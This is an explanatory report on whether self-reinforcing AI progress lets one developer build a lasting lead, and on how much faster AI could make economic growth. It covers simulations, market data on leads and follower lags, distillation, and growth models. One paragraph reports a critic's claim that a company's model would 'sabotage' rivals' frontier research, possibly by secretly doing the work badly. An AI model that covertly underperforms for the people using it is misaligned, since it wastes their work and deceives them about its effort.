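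**Deployment that yields learning.** Wide use of AI gives the leader data and experience, which improve its technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Even if the gaps in technology and use would each close on their own, this feedback makes the lead grow when βρ > λxλz. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, each gap would halve in three and a half years on its own, and λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps eventually double about every seven years.

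When hardware limits deployment and investment responds quickly to profits, a developer's lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. A hardware shortage holds the follower back more than the leader, because the follower can't afford to expand as fast.

If λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 0.9, meaning the leader learns a lot from deployment, its lead grows when μ is above about 0.036. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.003 with spending about 0.3 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and a μ of 0.1 with spending 10 per cent. On that scale, the leader would have to spend more than about 3.6 per cent of its GDP, or 5.7 per cent if β were only 0.5. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about 410 billion dollars a year, or 0.4 per cent of world GDP. The share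 would be higher for a country that hosts much of this infrastructure.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21 per cent of the simulations, the follower was on course to catch up. In another 28 per cent, the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

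A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it grew or closed. When investment responded quickly, the follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the simulations, whether the head start was three months or two years. But the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

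Sytsma also tested what a follower could still do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows its research and expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The last two columns show how often the strongest version of each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

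| How the lead fed itself | Simulations that reached a hundredfold gap | Typical time to reach it | Prevented by denial | Prevented by containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 1,942 | About 10 years, with some as fast as 3 | 12% | 1% |
| Reinvestment in hardware (80) or learning from deployment (2) | 82 | About 14.5 years | 93% | 19% |

Weaker denial also helped when technology wasn't self-reinforcing. The medium version prevented 68 per cent of these hundredfold gaps, and the weakest prevented 30 per cent. When technology was self-reinforcing, even the strongest denial usually only delayed the outcome, by 1.3 years on average.

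Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, but this doesn't mean self-reinforcement is likely in reality. It occurs when λx is positive, and positive values make up five eighths of the range for λx, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations must have had it. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. The 5 per cent figure is more relevant for someone who expects AI knowledge to keep spreading faster than the leader's technology can reinforce itself.

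Learning from deployment was rarely the cause on its own, although its condition is easy to meet. With the values in the table, λxλz never exceeds 0.11 when both gaps tend to close, while β and ρ each average 0.5. But as the leader uses more AI, it soon runs short of hardware, and the outcome then depends on how much income it reinvests.

The policies also fail against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how Sytsma defined them. The strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which is little help if λx is 0.3 or 0.5. A follower that obtained the leader's algorithms could reduce λx by much more.

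Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented about 25 per cent of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough, twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. Some of this benefit comes from the 20-year limit. Apart from the hardware constraint, the equations are the same for small and large gaps, so a policy that can reverse a small gap can also reverse a large one. If a policy only slows the gap's growth, starting early means the gap has further to grow before it reaches a hundredfold.

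### The guess that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader

The highest value of λx comes from an estimate of how much automated research would help the leader:

**λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4**

Here, 1.4 is the yearly logarithmic growth in AI software efficiency when it doubles every six months. Automated research multiplies this pace by m, which Sytsma sets at 4 based on Eth and Davidson's estimates. The share of software progress that improves technology more broadly is s, which Sytsma sets at one half. The share of the speed-up that stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can is θ (theta), which Sytsma simply assumes is a quarter. These values make λx about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

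The result is very sensitive to θ. If only 5 per cent of the speed-up stayed with the leader, λx would be about 0.1. If all of it did, λx would be 2.1, and the technology gap would double every four months.

The model also uses this number in a way that doesn't match the formula. The formula gives a fixed yearly increase in the technology gap, assuming the leader's software keeps improving faster by a constant margin. But in the model, λx multiplies the existing gap, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The two give the same growth only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. From that point, constant growth of 0.5 a year would take about seven years to produce a hundredfold technology gap, while a λx of 0.5 would take about three. The simulations with self-reinforcing technology may therefore be too fast.

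Other assumptions could make leads look more durable than they would be. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that its owners can always control it. The values in the table stay fixed within each simulation, so the follower doesn't catch up any faster when there is more to copy. If it did, Sytsma notes, some runaway gaps would level off at a very large size. The model also leaves out alliances and most trade, and it measures income rather than military power.

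### Building on the leader's latest model

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of AI companies' spending on labour and computing power, has argued that self-improvement may not protect a leader at all. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to build its seventh, and its seventh to build its eighth. Once the company sells access to the eighth model, a rival can use it to build a ninth. The rival could then take the lead without paying to develop the seventh or eighth.

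If this worked perfectly, the leader would keep almost none of its speed-up, and θ would be close to zero. But access to a model gives a rival only an equally good AI researcher. The rival would still lack the leader's training methods and data, and it might have fewer chips. It would have to rediscover much of what the leader knew before it could go further, though the AI might help it do so quickly.

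The leader can also keep its best model to itself. It could instead sell a weaker general model, a very capable model for narrow tasks, or products its AI has made. If running AI researchers takes a lot of computing power, the leader could release the model but limit how much each customer uses it. All of these measures would fail if someone stole the model.

Delaying a model's release becomes more effective as progress speeds up. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month delay leaves customers with a model that has a little over half the effective compute of the leader's newest one. When it grows 10,000-fold a year, the same delay leaves them with a tenth.

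But a company that doesn't sell its best model also gives up revenue. This matters little if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, but a company that has to keep buying chips needs customers or patient investors. Withholding is also harder when another company sells a model that is almost as good, because the leader loses customers and its rivals lose very little. The fast-follower argument is therefore strongest when progress depends on chips and several developers are close together.

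### Shared improvements that speed up the whole field

Followers may also help the leader. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that AI progress across a whole field can sustain its own acceleration even if no single developer could do so alone. For one developer, the condition resembles the one from Cunningham and colleagues:

**R = χ × a / σ > 1**

The symbol a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, training and release. The symbol σ (sigma), which here does not mean the elasticity of substitution, is how quickly further progress becomes harder. As in that condition, improvements build on one another if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

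With several developers, Burtsev also counts how much each one's improvements help the others. Suppose there are three, each with an R of 0.6, and each improvement gives each of the other two a quarter of its value in the next round. If developer A makes an improvement worth 1, the next round brings 0.6 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The total is 1.1, and it rises to 1.21 the round after. The field is accelerating, although each developer's progress would fade if it worked alone. Meanwhile, A's advantage over B and C shrinks from 1 to 0.35 and then to 0.12.

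Suppose A stops sharing but still learns from the others. B and C can then build only on each other's work, so each of their improvements leads to a total of 0.85 further improvements in the next round. A's own feedback is only 0.6. Because both figures are below 1, the acceleration fades across the whole field. By withholding its improvements, A would protect its lead but lose the help that rivals using those improvements would have given it.

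Burtsev compares three hypothetical versions of the AI industry. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means reaching half the capability possible with current methods, and superintelligence means reaching 80 per cent of it. Research effort is relative to a common baseline.

| Industry | Research effort | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | Same as baseline | 10.4 | 6.1 |
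| Open field where developers share a lot | 20% lower | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition with some sharing between blocs | 20% higher | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open field gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, even though its developers put in the least effort. In the closed version, where the strongest laboratory starts with an R of exactly 1, the gaps between developers gradually widen.

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the amount of sharing to illustrate the idea, so these numbers aren't forecasts. We can't conclude from them that openness would speed up AI in reality, because a company might invest less in research if its rivals could use the results. But the mathematical point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Someone who measured the feedback inside a single company could find it too weak to sustain acceleration and miss that the industry as a whole had passed the threshold.

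### Who gains power from each loop

How concentrated power becomes also depends on what the leader needs from others. Forethought expects control in a software explosion to go to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. This would most likely happen in the United States, because most AI computing power is there and most leading developers are American. If the explosion were large enough, a single company could pull far ahead of everyone else.

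If AI also has to improve chip technology, the owners of the chip supply chain gain influence because the leading developer would need their cooperation to keep up the pace. These owners still wouldn't control the AI directly. Forethought therefore expects power to spread to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all play a large part in making chips or chipmaking machines.

Power would spread furthest if progress also required new chip factories. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states would then be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand their industry quickly and have more permissive rules. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, it suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage over democracies in that case.

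One country can get further ahead of the others even if many take part. Under Sytsma's condition for reinvestment in hardware, a country that invests more of its income in data centres can keep increasing its lead, even while AI knowledge spreads freely. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an advantage without the best AI models. Restricting its access to the most advanced AI might therefore not be enough to keep it behind.

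Rivals could also catch up when progress moves from software to hardware. In the Forethought scenario where software stalls after improving by about three orders of magnitude, they could reach the leader's level of software during the wait for chips and factories. But in a faster scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and AI uses its new abilities to shorten the delays in making chips. The next loops would then start before software slowed down, so rivals would have no pause in which to catch up.

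## What the market shows about leads so far

If AI-assisted research were already increasing a developer's lead, the same company should stay on top for longer and its followers should fall further behind. Public data up to mid-2026 don't clearly show either. The companies at the top keep overtaking one another, and developers with far fewer chips have mostly stayed four to eight months behind. But public data leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, where a growing lead would appear first.

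### A new leader every seven weeks

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders from then until June 2026. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

Epoch AI tracks the leading model rather than the leading company, which exaggerates how often rivals overtook each other. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's own o1, so the company led for 194 days in a row. The index scores suggest that OpenAI also led from December 2025 until at least June 2026, with several models in turn.

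That second lead was very small. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each. In the slightly different scores that Epoch AI used in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which is only 2 points in seven weeks, so a company can take the lead just by releasing its model a few weeks after its rival.

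Anthropic seems to have been catching up recently rather than pulling ahead. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 4 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the leader. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace since October 2025, yet by June its best released model had only matched OpenAI's.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Many of the best come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the performance of these models shows how well followers keep up.

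Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag by taking the best one available on each day and finding the last date when the leading model wasn't clearly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher at least 5 per cent of the time. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The six-month figure fits better with the average score gap, which was 8 points, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

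Government institutes run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for hacking skills, from October 2026.

| Followers | Test | Time behind the leaders |
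|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter measure |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking skills (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Hacking skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
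| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |

The lag varies more between tests than between years. It grew slightly on the ECI but shrank on AISI's hacking tests, so there is no clear trend.

On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

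GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. Its result therefore doesn't show how long followers will take to match those two. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later Chinese model did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at hacking.

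A model can therefore trail by only a few months and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) uses a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, had the same score, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

### What public scores leave out

Public tests probably make followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then really be seven or eight. That is close to CAISI's figure, which relies partly on tests that developers couldn't see. The private results may overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open-weight models through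 outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for measuring leads. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, appears in Epoch AI's data as unreleased and has no ECI score. Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for a month before releasing it. Followers who are four months behind its public models are then five months behind its best one. If the leader starts holding models back for five months, the true gap grows to nine months, although the public lag is still four.

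METR's higher estimate of Anthropic's speed-up includes unreleased models, so Anthropic's private lead over followers could be growing. But OpenAI and Google also have unreleased models, so the estimate doesn't show whether its lead over them is growing.

### How followers manage with fewer chips

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the essay, Anson Ho asks how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay so close to them.

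Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to match a known capability, but they probably can't explain such short lags alone. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power for training needs about two years to match the leader's model. Even if efficiency rises tenfold each year, the developer needs one year. Followers must therefore be learning from the leaders' work or putting a larger share of their computing power into training.

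The computing power needed to match a given score can fall even faster than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores about the same on the ECI as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computing power to train. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall about 15-fold in a year. This is only one pair of models, though, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

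Ho thinks distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most. He estimates it can reduce the computing power they need several-fold. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Ho says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way.

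Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Followers also have to train their models by trial and error to make them reason well across many kinds of task.

Developers can also catch up by copying a method that has already worked for someone else. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis on a LessWrong mirror site, finds that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's first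 reasoning model.

Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, but they move both to and from the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders can also use what open-weight developers publish. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research. Ho concludes that followers probably can't fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

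Developers behind the leader may not need to catch up to take many of its customers, if their models match last year's leading model and cost much less to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at its developer's advertised price. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

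### What leaders keep from rivals

The leading companies try to limit copying. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, which rivals could use as training data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. If Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese developers are true, such terms are hard to enforce. A company can protect its best model more effectively by offering it only to selected customers.

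A developer can also refuse to serve a rival. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. Cursor can still use models from other developers, including open-weight ones that nobody can withdraw, so the decision may cost OpenAI revenue without slowing its rival much.

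In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticised Anthropic for using its top model in its own frontier AI research. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he claimed that Anthropic had said it would "sabotage" others who tried to do the same. This is a critic's description, and the quoted passage doesn't make clear whether the model would openly refuse such work or secretly do it badly. A rival could stop using a model that refused, but secret sabotage could waste months of its research.

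Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which everyone except the company with the best model could use that model for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, as in the fast-follower argument, and the ban would then apply to that rival instead. The rule would shorten leads but wouldn't necessarily slow progress. Howard wants more people to have access, and he doesn't want to slow progress.

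### Chips and revenue as protection

Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned stock market listing on 26 October 2026. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from about 1.2 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its computing and infrastructure costs rose from 2.33 billion to 8.95 billion. Those costs went from about twice its revenue to 55 per cent of it, which leaves much more money for research and new chips.

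Anthropic reported a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the half-year, but 72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), from the Kenyan news site Kahawatungu, reports that the company made an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter, on revenue of 11.56 billion.

Revenue run rates, which multiply a recent month or quarter to give a yearly figure, are less certain. Anthropic left its run rate blank in the filing. Cloutier and colleagues put it above 65 billion dollars in August. Second-quarter revenue works out to only 46 billion a year, but revenue was rising rapidly. If it grew steadily at the pace seen between the first and second quarters, June would have brought in about 5 billion dollars, or 60 billion a year, which makes the analysts' figure plausible. OpenAI filed for its own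 listing confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders can't compare its accounts with Anthropic's.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns today. The computing contracts in its IPO filing total roughly 637 billion dollars by Kahawatungu's count, or almost 14 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. One lease costs about 25 billion dollars a year for five years. Anthropic can afford this only if its revenue keeps rising quickly, but it warns investors that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

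Few followers could sign contracts of this size, so chips and revenue protect the leading group from newcomers. They do less to protect any one company in it. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX's AI business, both of which develop competing models. If these suppliers needed more chips for their own research, Anthropic might have to pay more or find other suppliers when its contracts ended.

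Automated research would make owning chips more valuable. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower but only twice as many good researchers. If labour and computing power count equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the leader's research effort is about 4.5 times the follower's. If AI then does all the research, the leader can run ten times as many AI researchers, so its effort rises to ten times the follower's. Giving the follower an equally good open-weight model wouldn't change this, because the follower would still have only a tenth of the chips to run it on.

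In April, Ho thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. He expected it to grow over the next few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stayed the same. METR's later finding makes this more likely, although it covers only one company and doesn't measure how much its rivals have sped up.

### Signs of a lead that feeds itself

The frequent changes in the lead fit the catch-up view, but they are weak evidence about automated research because most of the 17 changes came before October 2025, when people still did most of the work. The cost of matching older models kept falling into 2026, which also fits the catch-up view.

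The evidence that leads compound is stronger for the leading group than for any one company. Epoch AI finds that every leading model on the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. The economic loop alone could explain this, and Anthropic's revenue growth is evidence only for that loop.

A wider gap in scores would fit both views, because the gap grows when progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays constant. The lag is therefore more informative, especially if it includes unreleased models. An increase from three to four months is too small to settle the question, because Epoch AI averaged over different periods and the scores are uncertain.

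If leads compound strongly, the effect should soon be visible. In the RAND model, a technology gap grows by up to about 65 per cent a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open-weight and leading models would reach 13 points within a year, well outside Epoch AI's current range of 7 to 11 points. At about 10 per cent, it would reach only 8.8 points, which would be indistinguishable from today's gap. A similar gap next year would therefore be evidence against strong compounding between released models, but leaders could still be building an advantage that grows more slowly, or a faster-growing one in models they haven't released.

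## Whether faster AI progress reaches the economy

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied when AI could make economic growth explosive. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the 2017 study found explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks that machines can't do may hold growth back. Whether faster AI progress would bring double-digit growth depends largely on how much those tasks limit output and how long machines remain unable to do them.

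### Half of all work at almost no cost

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, and people keep doing the other half as before. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI's tasks and people's. The table shows total output as a multiple of its old level, calculated with the same formula used for labour and computing power in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does its half 10 times as productively | 1,000 times as productively | Ceiling |
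|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Output keeps rising as AI improves if substitution is easy, but if substitution is poor, output can at most double, or rise by at most about a third if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings can't put up many more houses with the same number of bricklayers. Economists call tasks like bricklaying weak links because they limit total output.

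When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a tenfold productivity gain in the tasks AI does already brings most of the benefit, so further growth has to come from AI taking over more tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. Unlimited free mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3.

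These calculations assume that output in the remaining half of the tasks stays the same. If everyone whose work AI took over moved into those tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output there would double. Total output would then rise up to 2.7-fold if the elasticity were 0.3, and up to fourfold if it were 0.5. Retraining programmers as electricians, for example, would take years, but in the long run weak links limit output less than the table suggests.

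### An acceleration that takes decades

Charles Jones returned to weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the journal version, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he points out that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. He calls his views speculative and says they may well be wrong.

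Jones began working for Anthropic on 30 June 2026, while on leave from Stanford. The company first contacted him about a job after he had finished the article, so the job is unlikely to have influenced his conclusions.

Jones has also estimated, with Christopher Tonetti, how much automation contributed to past growth. They calculate that if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines have improved faster than people, so the economy gained mainly by giving machines more tasks. But Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic". If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their data would imply that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather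 than at least 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future at two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

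If AI can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. However, at the slower speed, growth over the next 75 years looks the same as it would with full automation, so people could learn almost nothing from growth statistics about which future was coming.

Other writers think these paths are much too slow. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. The two sides can reach opposite conclusions from the same equations if they disagree about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

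### Machines that make machines, and machines that do research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, finds that automating production raises growth by itself, but automating research may not.

A shortage of workers can't hold back fully automated production. Suppose every 2.50 dollars of machines and buildings produce one dollar of output a year without human help, and their owners reinvest 20 cents of that dollar. The reinvestment adds 8 per cent a year to the value of the machines and buildings, and wear takes away 5 per cent, so output can grow by 3 per cent a year without any new ideas or extra workers. If better designs let 1.25 dollars of machines and buildings produce the same dollar of output, output grows by 11 per cent a year.

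Suppose instead that AI increases research effort a hundredfold but people still do all other work. Suppose also that each doubling of research effort raises productivity by about 26%, in line with the figures that Jones and Tonetti take from earlier studies of the whole economy. Productivity would eventually be 4.6 times as high. If that took 30 years, it would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, but growth would then return to its old rate unless research effort kept rising faster than before.

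Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of temporary effect to that of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. After that, output stayed higher, but the boost to growth ended.

A software-only loop could produce a similar burst of growth. If it made all mental work free and the rest of the economy took five years to benefit, Jones and Tonetti's calculations would imply the following extra growth.

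| Elasticity of substitution | Total gain in output | Extra growth for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 3.5 percentage points a year |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8.4 percentage points a year |
| 0.75 | 238% | 28 percentage points a year |

At an elasticity of 0.5, economic growth would reach double digits once ordinary growth of 2 per cent is included. It would then fall back unless robots had begun to take over physical work. A software-only loop can therefore cause fast growth for a few years, but sustaining it requires more machines, and eventually machines that need very few people.

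The chip-production loop affects the economy more directly, because factories that make chips and robots add to the equipment that produces everything else. It would still slow down if inputs could not easily replace one another, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues' innovation-network model does not include.

Growth can be fast well before full automation, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the *GATE* simulation may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. In a simple calculation, output can double if AI does 30 per cent of tasks for free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and all the displaced workers move to other tasks. Doubling over four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, but over 20 years it adds less than 4 percentage points a year.

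### The case for 4 to 5 per cent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (9 September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but think growth above 10 per cent in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, though they say it isn't a forecast. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent.

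Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This calculation is a helpful check on claims about growth, but it doesn't show that such growth is impossible. Diane Coyle, in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), compares Anthropic's most extreme growth scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century. But China could copy technology that richer countries already had, while advanced economies would have to invent or build most of what they needed for the first time.

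According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of these conditions:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on things that still require human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
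- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

Five independent conditions, each with a 60 per cent chance, would all hold only 8 per cent of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, because AI that could do almost any job would also be better at research and at defending computers. The last condition may not be necessary, because automated production can raise growth without automated research. Moll and Imas themselves say that a standard textbook model with automation can produce a short-term growth explosion.

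Many other economists share their doubts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050 even if AI progress were extremely rapid by 2030. Respondents had to assume rapid progress, so doubts about AI capabilities can't explain their low estimate. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may start with different beliefs about how quickly the world can change.

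### If AI removes the weak links

Fast, economy-wide automation is the most important condition, because weak links limit growth only until they are automated. Suppose again that the elasticity is 0.3, AI does its tasks for free and displaced workers always move to the remaining tasks. If AI's share of tasks rises from 50 to 95 per cent, output becomes about 27 times as large. Growth averages 8.6 per cent a year if that rise takes 40 years, and 39 per cent a year if it takes ten. Rapid automation could therefore cause explosive growth even in a model where tasks are very poor substitutes for each other.

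Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) similarly argue that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, and that rapid automation would raise output dramatically. After considering nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they conclude that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast if AI could replace most human labour.

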